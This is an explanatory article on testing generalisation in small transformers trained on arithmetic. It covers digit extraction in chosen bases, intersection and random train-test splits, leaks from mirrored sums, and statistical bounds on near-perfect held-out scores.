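# Held-out number and base combinations as a test of generalisation in transformers trained on arithmetic

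## The digit-extraction task and its held-out result

Researchers who study how neural networks generalise often train small ones on arithmetic, because they can list every possible question, know every correct answer, and choose which questions appear in training. They keep some questions out of training and test the network on them afterwards. These held-out questions can be new combinations of parts that did appear in training. For example, the number 255 may appear in many training questions and base 16 in many others, while the two appear together only in the test.

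A network that scores well on unseen combinations has learned more than a list of answers, but its method may still be limited. For example, it could work for every number up to 999 and fail at 1,000. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to report single digits of numbers in different bases. It answered 99.83% of its held-out questions correctly, but they warn against taking that figure as proof of a general method.

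### One digit in a chosen base

Ordinary notation writes a number as a sum of powers of ten, so 255 means two hundreds, five tens and five ones. Any whole number from 2 upwards can replace ten as the base. In base 16 the places are worth 1, 16, 256 and so on, and 255 is 15 × 16 + 15 × 1. Digit extraction is the task of reporting the coefficient of B^D when the number N is written in base B, where D is the digit's position, counted from the right starting at zero. For 255 in base 16, the answer is 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 00 at position 2 because 255 contains no 256s. Programmers would write 255 in base 16 as FF, but answers in this task are always two decimal characters, so F is written as 15.

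One formula covers every case:

digit = floor(N / B^D) mod B

Dividing by B^D moves the wanted digit into the ones place. The floor operation then rounds down to a whole number, which discards everything to the right of that digit, and mod B takes the remainder after division by B, which discards everything to its left. For example, 999 in base 7 is 2625, and the digit at position 2, the third from the right, is 6. The formula gives the same digit, since 999 / 7^2 is a little over 20, which rounds down to 20, and dividing 20 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6.

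The formula sets no limit on the size of N, B or D. It also returns zero for any position beyond the leading digit, so the answer 00 for position 2 of 255 needs no special rule.

A pair is a number and a base, and a query is a pair plus one requested digit position. For example, 255 and 16 form one pair, and the three questions above are three queries about it.

### The network and its training

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens, which in this task are single characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. Within each layer, attention mixes information from other positions into each vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Darade and Thorat used a decoder, a transformer that passes information only from earlier positions to later ones and outputs a probability for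 each possible next token.

Digit order matters in arithmetic, since 16 and 61 contain the same characters but are different numbers. Most transformers add a position embedding to each token, a vector that depends on the token's position. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) compares small addition models with and without position information (OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the training data). A model with learned position embeddings got 92.0% of two-digit sums exactly right, while the version without any position information got 9.4%.

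The query for position 0 of 255 in base 16 takes 13 tokens in Darade and Thorat's format:

`N 2 5 5 B 1 6 D 0 O 1 5 E`

The letters N, B and D mark the three fields, O marks the start of the answer, and E marks its end. The network receives everything up to and including O and has to produce the rest. During training, each example appeared with its three fields in all six orders, so the network had to identify the base by its marker, not its position.

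The slots still matter because Darade and Thorat gave the network learned position embeddings and a maximum length of 13. By a character count, the number 1,000 would push the O marker from the tenth slot to the eleventh, where it never appeared in training, and a six-digit number would leave no slot from which to produce the second answer digit. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, left position encodings out of their networks because, in their account, a model that encodes absolute position cannot generalise to sequences longer than those it saw in training.

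The digit-extraction network has 10 layers, vectors of 384 numbers, 12 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each layer, and a feed-forward width of 1,536. Calculated from these dimensions, the layers have about 17.7 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), excluding the embeddings. Darade and Thorat trained the network from scratch, starting with random weights, so it had no earlier training on text or other arithmetic.

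The questions cover every N from 0 to 999 and every B from 2 to 30. Each pair has one query for every digit position in the number, plus one for the next position up, whose answer is 00. Darade and Thorat capped the digit position D at 9 so that it would fit in one character. The cap removes the extra query only for numbers from 512 upwards in base 2, which have ten digits. Calculated from these ranges, the total is 29,000 pairs and 119,628 queries.

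The questions are divided into training, validation and test sets. The network adjusts its weights using the training set. Darade and Thorat kept the version of the network from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best validation result, then measured it on the test set. Each test question pairs a number and a base that both appear in training, but never together.

Darade and Thorat repeated the whole experiment with three seeds, which fix the random choices in a run. The held-out numbers and bases also changed with the seed, so the three networks differed in their held-out questions as well as their initial weights.

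### The score

The measure is exact-answer accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if both digits are right. The network produces the first digit, adds it to the input, and then produces the second, choosing the most probable character each time. A wrong first digit may therefore make the second wrong too.

Scoring whole answers is stricter than scoring characters one at a time. Shintani trained one addition model on the same sums in two layouts, with and without an extra leading zero. On the sums with the extra zero, the model predicted 85% of characters correctly when given the correct preceding ones, but got only 44% of whole answers right.

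Darade and Thorat report a mean held-out accuracy of 99.83% across the three seeds, with individual scores of 99.50%, 100% and 100%. Each test set combined 100 numbers with 5 bases, giving 500 pairs and, by calculation, about 2,000 queries, so the one imperfect network made roughly ten mistakes. A smaller network with 5 layers, trained with one seed, reached 99.89%, so the result does not depend on having ten layers. Three runs are too few to estimate how the score would vary across many more, and Darade and Thorat describe their confidence intervals as summaries of these three networks only.

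The score is also weak evidence of how well transformers handle bases in general. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) includes an experiment on full base conversion, in which the network must write out every digit of the converted number. The numbers ran up to 10^12, and each model trained on 700 million of them. Only 8 of 108 models reached 98% accuracy, and all 8 converted from base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, or from base 12 to base 24. Four others scored between 1% and 47%, and the rest stayed below 0.2%. Near-perfect accuracy is much easier to reach in digit extraction on numbers below 1,000, because the model outputs only one digit and the inputs come from a small, densely sampled set.

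Darade and Thorat take the score to show that the network reliably maps queries to answers within the trained range without relying on memorised test pairs, but not to prove unbounded algorithmic generalisation. The weaker claim is enough for their paper, because they mainly want to know whether the network actually uses the intermediate quantities of the formula, such as B^D, that can be decoded from its internal vectors.

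### Three ways to earn the score

Three kinds of method could lie behind correct answers, and they differ in how far they reach.

Memorisation means answering from stored training examples, with no ability to answer a pair that was not stored. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this "sheer memorization" in the case of addition, where a model gives 99 for 42 + 57 only because that exact sum was in its training data. A network of this size could plausibly store the training answers as a table, since it has millions of weights and there are about 120,000 possible queries.

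A bounded solution answers unseen pairs inside the trained range but fails beyond it. Such a solution can still do real arithmetic within that range. By calculation, only 77 powers B^D with D of at least 1 are no larger than 999 for bases 2 to 30. A network could store those 77 values, learn to compare three-digit numbers with them, and answer every query in the range correctly. But it would not have 2^10 stored and would have no way to compute it.

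A general procedure works for any number, base and digit position, as the formula does. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*. By their definition, a model generalises algorithmically if its probability of answering the test problems correctly exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is the error. The test problems may use only basic elements and operations that also appeared in training. The strong form of the definition requires a uniformly small error under every valid division of the problems into training and test. Their set of problems has no largest member, because one can always combine its elements again. Darade and Thorat's three seeds give three such divisions, all limited to numbers below 1,000.

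The difference between a bounded solution and a general procedure matters in practice because training can produce either one on the same task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort sequences of 16 numbers. They held the order of the training data fixed and varied only the initial weights. The trained networks fell into two groups, both with perfect measured accuracy at length 16. On longer sequences, one group kept sorting almost perfectly and the other did not.

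Even at short lengths, the weaker group could not sort a run of consecutive integers. Such inputs are so rare in random samples that this failure did not show up in the accuracy figure. The stronger group has been shown to work only up to the longest sequence that its vocabulary of numbers allows, so calling it "general" also overstates the evidence.

For digit extraction the three explanations make the following predictions.

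| Explanation | Pair seen in training | Unseen pair within the trained range | Number above 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Correct | Right only by luck | Right only by luck |
| Bounded solution | Correct | Correct | Fails |
| General procedure | Correct | Correct | Correct, provided the network can take the longer input |

By calculation, at least 24% of all queries have the answer 00, because nearly every pair has one query beyond its leading digit. A stored table that answered 00 for every missing pair would score about a quarter or better on a typical test, but still far below 99.83%.

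The proviso in the last row also matters, because a network can fail on a longer input for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. Shintani took the addition model that scored 92.0% on two-digit sums and gave it the same sums with an extra leading zero, so that 49 + 07 became 049 + 007. Exact accuracy fell to 0.08%. A wrong answer at 1,000 could also come from digits shifting to different slots, even if the network could otherwise handle numbers that large. A right answer there would be easier to interpret, since neither a stored table nor a solution that stops at 999 would be expected to produce it. The 99.83% comes entirely from unseen pairs within the trained range, where a bounded solution and a general procedure would give the same answers.

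## How combinations are divided between training and test

A held-out score depends on which combinations the researchers kept out of training. In Darade and Thorat's test, each number and base had appeared in training, and only the pairings were new, so their score of 99.83% does not measure how well the network would handle an unfamiliar base. Other designs also test numbers or bases that were absent from training.

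### The random pair split

A random pair split assigns each pair of inputs (operands) to training or test by chance. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Grokking* to train small transformers on tables of binary operations, which take two operands. One was addition modulo 97, which adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Its table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells, one for each pair. They trained the network on a randomly chosen fraction of the cells and tested it on the rest.

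Under this method practically every operand appears in training, so the test equations are new only in how they pair the operands. Power and colleagues did not require this, but it follows from the random draw. With half the table in training, a given number should be the first operand in about 48 training equations, and the chance that it never appears in that position is about 1 in 2^97.

Power and colleagues needed every number to appear in some of the training equations. They gave each number its own symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input showed that 45 and 46 share a digit. The network could learn what a symbol meant only from the training equations that contained it, so it could not have learned what 46 meant if every equation containing 46 had been withheld.

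Held-out combinations can be difficult even when the network has seen their operands in training. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to generalise within the training budget even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues concluded that it had effectively memorised the training equations.

Held-out accuracy also depends on how long the network is trained. When trained on half the table for division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps (updates of the weights), but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out ones. Power and colleagues called this delayed rise in held-out accuracy grokking. The network showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, so a researcher who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised.

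A network can also generalise and memorise at the same time. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network without attention on modular addition. They put a random half of the pairs in the training set and gave 35% of those pairs random answers. The network learned the random answers and still scored close to 100% on the held-out pairs. It did so without weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step.

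Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained network, starting with those whose weights least resembled the known general solution. Accuracy on the corrupted examples fell, while held-out accuracy stayed high. The network had therefore learned a rule for addition and memorised the corrupted examples in largely separate neurons. A high held-out score is evidence that a network has learned the rule, but the network may also have memorised some training answers.

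### The intersection split

Darade and Thorat used an intersection split, which tests a pair only if both its number and its base are on the test lists. It has four steps:

1. Choose a list of test numbers and a list of test bases.
2. Put a pair in the test set if its number and its base are both on those lists.
3. Choose validation numbers and validation bases, and build the validation set in the same way.
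4. Train on all the remaining pairs.

A small example without a validation set uses the numbers 10 to 15 and the bases 2 to 5, which form 24 pairs. The test numbers are 11 and 14, and the test bases are 3 and 5. Each cell below shows its row's number written in its column's base.

| Number | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 | Base 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1010 | 101 | 22 | 20 |
| 11 | 1011 | 102 (test) | 23 | 21 (test) |
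| 12 | 1100 | 110 | 30 | 22 |
| 13 | 1101 | 111 | 31 | 23 |
| 14 | 1110 | 112 (test) | 32 | 24 (test) |
| 15 | 1111 | 120 | 33 | 30 |

The training set has 20 pairs of a number and a base, and the test set has 4. For example, the network never trains on 11 in base 3, but it does train on 11 in bases 2 and 4, and on 10, 12, 13 and 15 in base 3.

Darade and Thorat allowed each list to hold up to 10% of the numbers or up to 20% of the bases. The following counts are calculated from the resulting list sizes:

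| Set | How it is formed | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 test numbers × 5 test bases | 500 |
| Validation | 100 validation numbers × 5 validation bases | 500 |
| Training | Everything else | 28,000 |
| Total | 1,000 numbers × 29 bases | 29,000 |

The counts are based on the assumption that the test and validation lists share no numbers or bases, which the paper does not state. A test number paired with a validation base goes into training, because the validation set contains only validation numbers. Each test number therefore appears in training with 24 other bases, and each test base with 900 other numbers.

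With a random split of 500 test pairs, by calculation, the number in a typical test pair would appear in training with 27 or 28 other bases, and the base with about 980 other numbers. These counts are only slightly higher than under the intersection split, which is therefore a little stricter. Both designs still include many training examples of each number and each base in the test pairs.

The two designs differ more in how widely the test pairs are spread. By calculation, 500 randomly chosen pairs would almost certainly include all 29 bases and about 400 different numbers, whereas an intersection split of the same size covers 5 bases and 100 numbers. Even if the lists for the three seeds never overlapped, they would include only 15 bases, so the test pairs behind the 99.83% left out at least 14 bases.

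The mix of bases in the test set could affect the score, because some bases are more difficult than others. A number below 1,000 has up to ten digits in base 2 but at most three in base 30. A test with several small bases therefore contains more queries, and more high digit positions, than a test with only large ones.

The narrow spread is useful for experiments that need closely matched questions. Darade and Thorat later copied internal signals between held-out questions that differed only in the number, only in the base or only in the digit position. An intersection split supplies many such matches because every test pair shares its base with 99 others and its number with 4 others. By calculation, a pair in a random test set of the same size would share its number with only about 0.5 others on average.

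The paper gives the sizes of the lists but not the rule for choosing their numbers and bases. This matters because nearby numbers often have similar digits. If the test numbers were drawn at random, about 99% of them would, by calculation, have at least one immediate neighbour in training with the same base. If they formed a consecutive run, most would have no such neighbour, which is the idea behind the block splits discussed in a later section.

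Darade and Thorat used a separate validation set to choose among the versions of each network from 1,000 epochs of training. The best of many versions usually leads partly by luck, so its validation score tends to be a little too high. The test score avoids this bias because the test pairs were not used to make the choice.

Power and colleagues used only a training set and a validation set. They compared operations by the best validation accuracy each network reached within 100,000 steps, so their figures may be slightly too high. The bias is too small to explain the gap between the operations that reached 100% and those that never generalised.

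### Withholding whole numbers or bases

Researchers can make the test harder without changing its questions by removing more pairs from the training data. The table below uses the same 500 test pairs throughout. The counts are calculated and ignore the validation set.

| Removed from training | Training pairs left | What is new in a test question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 500 test pairs | 28,500 | The pairing |
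| Every pair with a test base | 24,000 | The base |
| Every pair with a test number | 26,100 | The number |
| Every pair with a test base or a test number | 21,600 | The number and the base |

The last count is the 900 remaining numbers multiplied by the 24 remaining bases. Darade and Thorat report results only for the design that removes just the test pairs from the training data. This design tests whether the network can combine a number and a base that appeared separately in training.

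Removing every pair with a test base changes the question to whether the network can use a base for which it has never seen an answer. Suppose 17 is a test base. Under the intersection split, the network still trains on base 17 with 900 numbers, and it can learn from them that the third digit becomes nonzero at 289, which is 17². A network that stored this as a separate fact about base 17 would do well on the test.

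If base 17 is left out of training entirely, the network has no examples from which to learn the value of 17². It has to compute 17² or find the digit by another method that carries over from other bases. This design can therefore distinguish a network that has stored the powers of each base from one that can compute them, even though every number is below 1,000.

The answers for neighbouring bases would help little. For example, the ones digit of 437 is 5 in bases 16 and 18 but 12 in base 17, so a network that interpolated between bases would get the base 17 digit wrong.

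A good score on withheld bases would be strong evidence that the network had learned a method that works across bases. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because the network would have only 24 bases to learn from, which may be too few even for a network that could learn the general method from more.

A network could also fail on a withheld base simply because training never included one of the base's digits in the same position. Withholding base 17 avoids this problem, since training still includes 1 as the first digit of 16 and 18, and 7 as the last digit of 27. Base 30 is a poor choice to withhold because it is the only base in the range that starts with 3.

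Holding out every pair that contains a test number shows whether the network can handle a new number in a familiar base. This is possible in digit extraction because the network reads numbers as decimal characters. It may never have seen 437, but it has seen 4, 3 and 7 in the same places in other numbers. A network that had learned each number as a separate case would fail.

This test is probably easier than the one with new bases, at least if the 100 test numbers are scattered across the range. In base 17, 436, 437 and 438 differ only in their last digit, which is 11, 12 and 13 respectively. A network could therefore get two of the three digits of 437 right by copying them from a neighbouring number. A good score would rule out that the network had only memorised each number separately, but it would not show that the network had computed all the digits itself.

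When both the number and the base are new, the network has not trained directly on either. A good score in this case would be the most impressive of the four. After a poor score, researchers would need separate results for new numbers and new bases to find out which caused the errors.

A fair comparison of the four designs would also need training sets of equal size. Otherwise, a lower score might only be due to training on 21,600 pairs instead of 28,500. Researchers could randomly remove pairs from the larger sets until each had 21,600.

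The amount of training data can matter a great deal when it is close to the minimum needed to generalise. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using about 25% to 30% of all pairs for training. In that range, each one-point reduction in the percentage increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The smallest training set in the table above holds 74% of all pairs, so the effect may be milder in digit extraction, but only an experiment could confirm that.

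None of the four designs includes a number above 999 or a base above 30. Those inputs need separate tests, which a later section describes.

### Leaks between training and test

A leak occurs when a training example reveals the answer to a different-looking test question. The network can then score well on the test without having learned a rule that covers the test questions. Three kinds of leak are relevant to arithmetic: partly seen pairs, reordered prompts and mirrored sums.

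Partly seen pairs arise when researchers split the data by query. For example, 999 in base 7 is 2625. Suppose the query for position 2 is in the test set, while those for positions 0, 1 and 3 are in training. The training answers are 5, 2 and 2, and together with the number they fix the missing digit d:

999 = 2 × 343 + d × 49 + 2 × 7 + 5

The known terms add up to 705. Subtracting this from 999 leaves 294, which is 6 × 49, so d is 6. A network might not be able to combine its training examples in this way, but it would still have trained on 999 and 7 together, so the question would not test a new combination. Darade and Thorat avoided this leak by assigning whole pairs to either training or test, so that every digit position of a test pair stayed out of training.

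Each training example appeared in all six field orders. If a test query had also appeared in training in a different order, the network could have reproduced the answer from training by matching the marked fields. Darade and Thorat prevented this leak by making the six versions from training examples only, so no version of a test query appeared in training.

These steps are easy to do in the wrong order. If a researcher first wrote out all six versions of every query and then put a random 10% of the versions in the test set, almost every test prompt would have a copy in training with its fields rearranged. The chance that all five other versions of a given test prompt also landed in the test set would be about 1 in 100,000.

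Splitting pairs at random is a problem for addition because a + b equals b + a, and the split can put 12 + 45 in training and its mirror, 45 + 12, in the test. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured how much having the mirror in training helps small transformers trained on modular addition. They separated the held-out pairs whose mirror was in training from those whose mirror was also held out.

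One experiment used modulus 113 and put 20% of the table in training. When the network first got every training pair right, it correctly answered 28% of the held-out pairs whose mirror image was in training, but only 0.06% of the others. That works out to about 6% over all held-out pairs. Random guessing would give just under 1%, so the combined figure could be mistaken for early generalisation, even though nearly all of it came from mirrored pairs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that the leak is easy to exploit because the network represents a number by the same vector in either position.

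The same pattern appeared with modulus 61 and 33% of the table in training. Across ten runs, between 798 and 827 of the 2,494 held-out pairs had a mirror in training. In eight of the runs, the network got 90% of these right within 520 updates. On the pairs without a mirror in training, it typically needed about 3,500 updates to reach 50%.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan built a mirror-free split, in which no held-out pair a + b had its mirror, b + a, in training. They drew pairs without regard to order and put both orders of each chosen pair in training. This takes more training data because the second order of a sum adds little new information. Counting both orders as one sum, the mirror-free split needed 55% of the table to include about 1,040 distinct sums, while the random split included about as many with 33%.

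With the number of distinct sums matched in this way, accuracy on pairs whose mirror was not in training reached 10% after about 1,900 updates in the mirror-free split and 1,800 in the random split. Final accuracy was about 99% or higher in both. In these networks, the leak therefore inflated early scores much more than final ones. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also tried a mirror-free split with only 33% of the table, but in a single trial run the network did not generalise within 15,000 updates.

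With less favourable training settings, the placement of mirrors can determine whether the network generalises at all. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. With a random split, held-out accuracy eventually rose to near 100%. They then kept each pair and its mirror on the same side of the split, with 4,705 pairs on one side and 4,704 on the other. Held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions, although the training settings and amount of training data were the same.

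The two splits differ in coverage, the share of possible inputs that appears in training. Both cover about 50% of the ordered pairs, but if a + b and b + a count as one sum, the random split covers 74.7% of the sums and the mirror-free split only 50%. Describing the random split as training on half the table therefore understates how much of the task the training set covers.

Tian and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the coverage in two ways. They first relaxed the rule that kept mirrored pairs together. Full generalisation was still absent when 70% of mirrored pairs were on the same side of the split, but it returned at 60%, where coverage of distinct sums rose from 64.8% to 68.0%. They then varied the size of an ordinary random training set. Generalisation appeared as the training set grew from 40% to 45% of the table and coverage of distinct sums rose from 63.7% to 69.5%.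 The two coverage ranges overlap, which suggests that the number of distinct sums matters more than the number of training examples.

The threshold for addition varies between experiments. By calculation, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks generalised with about 55% of the distinct sums. Their training used weight decay and Tian and colleagues' did not, which may explain part of the difference. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed compared with most other changes they tried. But the first two studies also used different moduli and update rules, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

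Mirrors may also help explain why Power and colleagues found that operations whose result does not depend on the order of the operands tend to need less training data. They suggested this was because a transformer can easily learn to ignore position. Each training example in such an operation also gives the answer to a second cell of the table, which would have the same effect.

In digit extraction, swapping the number and the base gives a different problem, so training on one pair does not reveal the answer to the swapped pair. For example, 20 in base 16 has the digits 1 and 4, while 16 in base 20 has the single digit 16. However, some bases are related. Each digit in base 4, for instance, can be worked out from two digits in base 2. Answers can still leak this way when whole pairs are assigned to training or test, because a test number can appear in training with a related base.

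## What a high held-out score rules out

A network that had only stored its training answers would have to guess on every held-out query, so a high held-out score is evidence against memorisation only if guesses are usually wrong.

### Guessing without a stored answer

The easiest guess is 00, which is always right for the position just beyond the leading digit. In base 16, the numbers from 0 to 999 produce 3,728 queries, and 1,000 of them, about 27%, are for that position. A network that always answered 00 would also be right whenever the queried digit was a zero within the number. For example, 32 in base 16 is 20, so the answer at position 0 is 00. Base 16 has 111 such queries, which raise the network's score to 29.8%.

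A slightly better method would ignore the number and give the most common answer for the base and digit position. The table shows how both methods would do in three bases, calculated over all numbers up to 999.

| Base | Queries | Share beyond the leading digit | Score for always answering 00 | Score for the most common answer at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,490 | 5.4% | 48.0% | 52.1% |
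| 16 | 3,728 | 26.8% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| 30 | 3,070 | 32.6% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

Guessing works best in base 2, where every digit is 0 or 1, but even there it gets only about half the answers right. The weakest of Darade and Thorat's three networks scored 99.50%. A table of training pairs that guesses everything else cannot come close to that score, whichever bases were tested.

The score also rules out methods that ignore the requested position, because they would give the same answer to every query about a pair. For 999 in base 7, which is 2625, the five queries have the answers 5, 2, 6, 2 and 0, so no single answer is right more than twice.

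A network that has memorised its training data scores poorly on a held-out test. In *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to multiply a number by a fixed secret factor and give the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 83 there are only 83 possible inputs, and the networks got 100% of their training examples right in bases 8, 9 and 11. On held-out inputs, accuracy was largely 0% across the primes, bases and secret factors they tried.

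Lauter and colleagues found that the average distance between the network's answer and the correct one was between 30% and 33% of p. Two numbers drawn at random from the same range differ by about a third of p on average, so the networks did little better on new inputs than random guessing would. However, training stopped once the loss on held-out inputs had risen for five epochs in a row, so the experiment could not show whether accuracy would have risen much later, as in grokking.

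### What 2,000 queries can establish

Two of Darade and Thorat's three networks made no mistakes on their test queries, of which there were about 2,000 per network. A perfect score on a sample is still compatible with a small error rate. If a network's true error rate is p and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n queries is (1 − p)^n. The largest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time follows from

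(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

which gives p of about 0.15%. So with 95% confidence, the error rate is below 0.15%. A common shortcut for this calculation is to divide 3 by the number of observations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess the safety of treatments, recommends the shortcut for trials in which no patient had the side effect in question. Such a trial does not prove that the treatment never causes the side effect, but it limits how common the side effect can be.

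Here the error rate is a property of the training method more than of any one network, because each network had trained on every pair in the range except those in its own test and validation sets. The bound applies to how often a network trained in the same way would have failed on other pairs if Darade and Thorat had held those out instead.

It also depends on mistakes being independent, which is doubtful when all the queries share just 5 bases. If a network handled one base badly, its mistakes would cluster on that base.

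*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for clustered questions. The standard error measures how far a score would typically stray from the true accuracy because of the choice of questions. The correction adds a term to it:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If the answers in each cluster are all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single observation.

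The network that scored 99.50% made about ten mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the standard error would be 0.16 percentage points. If each of the five bases supplied 400 queries and all ten mistakes were in the same base, treating each base as a cluster would raise the standard error to 0.45 points.

However, five clusters are too few for this formula to be reliable. If the ten mistakes were spread evenly, two in each base, it would give an absurd standard error of zero. It would also give zero for the two networks that made no mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many observations, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and reports that they also fail on clustered questions.

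Resampling cannot measure the uncertainty in a perfect score either. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that estimates uncertainty by drawing whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. This accounts for the clustering, but if a network made no mistakes, every draw would score 100% and the interval would have no width.

A simpler approach is to count each base as one observation. If none of five randomly chosen bases fails, the 95% upper limit on the share of failing bases, f, comes from (1 − f)^5 = 0.05, which gives about 45%. This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of bases. There are only 29, so the exact limit is 12 of them, or 41%. Pooling all three test lists, and treating each as a separate random draw, lowers the limit to 4 of the 29 bases. The pooled limit also assumes that if one network fails on a base, all of them would.

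Failure on a whole base would be surprising, since each test base appeared in training with 900 numbers. But this expectation comes from the training data rather than the test score.

A gap in the digit positions tested is easier to imagine. Positions 8 and 9 occur only in base 2, because 999 has just seven digits in base 3. If Darade and Thorat chose the test bases at random, there is a 57% chance that base 2 was on none of the three test lists. In that case, no test query covered either position, although together they account for 1,616 of the 119,628 queries in the full range.

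### What the three seeds add

Darade and Thorat give a 95% interval of 99.50% to 100% for their mean score, which they obtained by resampling the three networks' scores with replacement 100,000 times. With only three scores, this method always gives an interval from the lowest score to the highest, so the interval adds no information to the scores. The chance of drawing the lowest score three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, and the same is true of the highest score.

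The gap between 99.50% and 100% could be due to harder bases, harder numbers or unlucky starting weights, because the held-out lists changed along with the starting weights. Researchers could measure the effect of the starting weights alone by training several networks with the same lists, but they would have to test many more bases to measure the effect of the base.

Researchers could test every number-base pair by rotating the held-out lists. They could divide the 1,000 numbers into 10 groups of 100 and the 29 bases into 6 groups of 4 or 5, then train a separate network for each combination of a number group and a base group, using that combination as the test set. Each pair would be in exactly one of the 60 test sets. Darade and Thorat trained three networks of this size, so the full rotation would take about 20 times as much computing.

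A complete rotation would remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test pairs. It would also show the error rate for each base and digit position. Some uncertainty about the training runs would remain, because each query would be tested on only one network. A smaller version with 10 runs could still include every number and every base at least once, but it would leave most pairings untested.

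### How much of the range is in training

Rotation would not change the coverage, which is 96.6% in Darade and Thorat's split. With so few pairs missing, a network can score highly just by filling small gaps between its training examples. A similar score after training on a small fraction of the pairs would be stronger evidence that it had learned a rule, because far fewer test pairs would closely resemble training pairs.

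Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, measured how few examples a transformer needs on a different task, computing one step of the Collatz sequence. A step halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1, so 10 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 16. The network reads the digits of n in a fixed base and writes the result in the same base.

She drew a training set of fixed size from the whole numbers between 1 and 200,000, and tested each network on 5,000 others from the same range. As in digit extraction, an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. She repeated this with training sets of different sizes, training for up to 30,000 updates each time, and estimated the size at which held-out accuracy first reached 90%. The table gives her results for two seeds, along with calculated shares of the range.

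| Base | Training numbers needed for 90% | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 402 and 417 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1,638 and 1,764 | 0.8% to 0.9% |
| 24 | 2,003 and 2,047 | 1.0% |
| 16 | 5,115 and 5,812 | 2.6% to 2.9% |
| 8 | 5,934 and 6,523 | 3.0% to 3.3% |
| 2 | 7,207 and 7,451 | 3.6% to 3.7% |

The 90% threshold is well below Darade and Thorat's score. To reach at least 99.8% with both seeds, her networks needed about 2,000 numbers in base 6 and between 16,000 and 32,000 in base 8. That is 1% of the range in base 6 and 8% to 16% in base 8, still far less than 96.6%.

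Gomezjurado Gonzalez attributes the differences between bases to how carries move between digits when the network computes 3n + 1. Working from right to left, each digit d receives a carry c from the digit to its right, and 3d + c is divided by the base. The remainder is the new digit, and the whole-number quotient is the carry for the next digit.

In base 6, the incoming carry never affects the outgoing one. For example, when the digit d is 5 and the incoming carry c is 0, 1 or 2, 3d + c is 15, 16 or 17, and all three give an outgoing carry of 2. Each digit of the answer for an odd number therefore depends only on the digit in the same place and the one to its right.

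In base 8, the digit 5 produces a carry of 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and a carry of 2 if it is 1 or 2. The carry from the digit 2 also depends on the incoming carry. So in a long run of 2s and 5s, changing the last digit can change the first digit of the answer.

Before training, she wrote down three comparisons that would distinguish the carry explanation from a simpler one, that shorter inputs are easier to learn. All three supported the carry explanation. For instance, base 6 needed far fewer training numbers than base 8, even though base 6 inputs are longer.

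She then replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, for which carries stay local in bases divisible by 5. Base 10 now needed about 470 numbers, while base 6 needed around 10,000, so base 6 is probably not just an easy base. Local carries can't be the full explanation, though, because with 3n + 1, base 6 needs fewer numbers than bases 12 and 24, where carries are just as local.

The carry explanation also shows why training on a small percentage of the range can be enough. Base 6 has only 36 combinations of a digit and its right-hand neighbour. By calculation, the odd numbers in a training set of 410 would contain each combination about 30 times on average. The training set covers only 0.2% of the numbers but includes every local piece of the 3n + 1 calculation many times. A high score after training on a small share of the inputs is therefore much more impressive when the answer cannot be put together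 from a few familiar pieces.

### When more examples do not help

Converting a whole number from one base to another usually cannot be done piece by piece. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, François Charton and Ashvni Narayanan tested 108 networks on this task to find out whether networks that read numbers in various bases might first translate them into binary. All but 8 failed. Charton and Narayanan concluded that the networks learned to convert only in the trivial case where one base is a multiple of the other.

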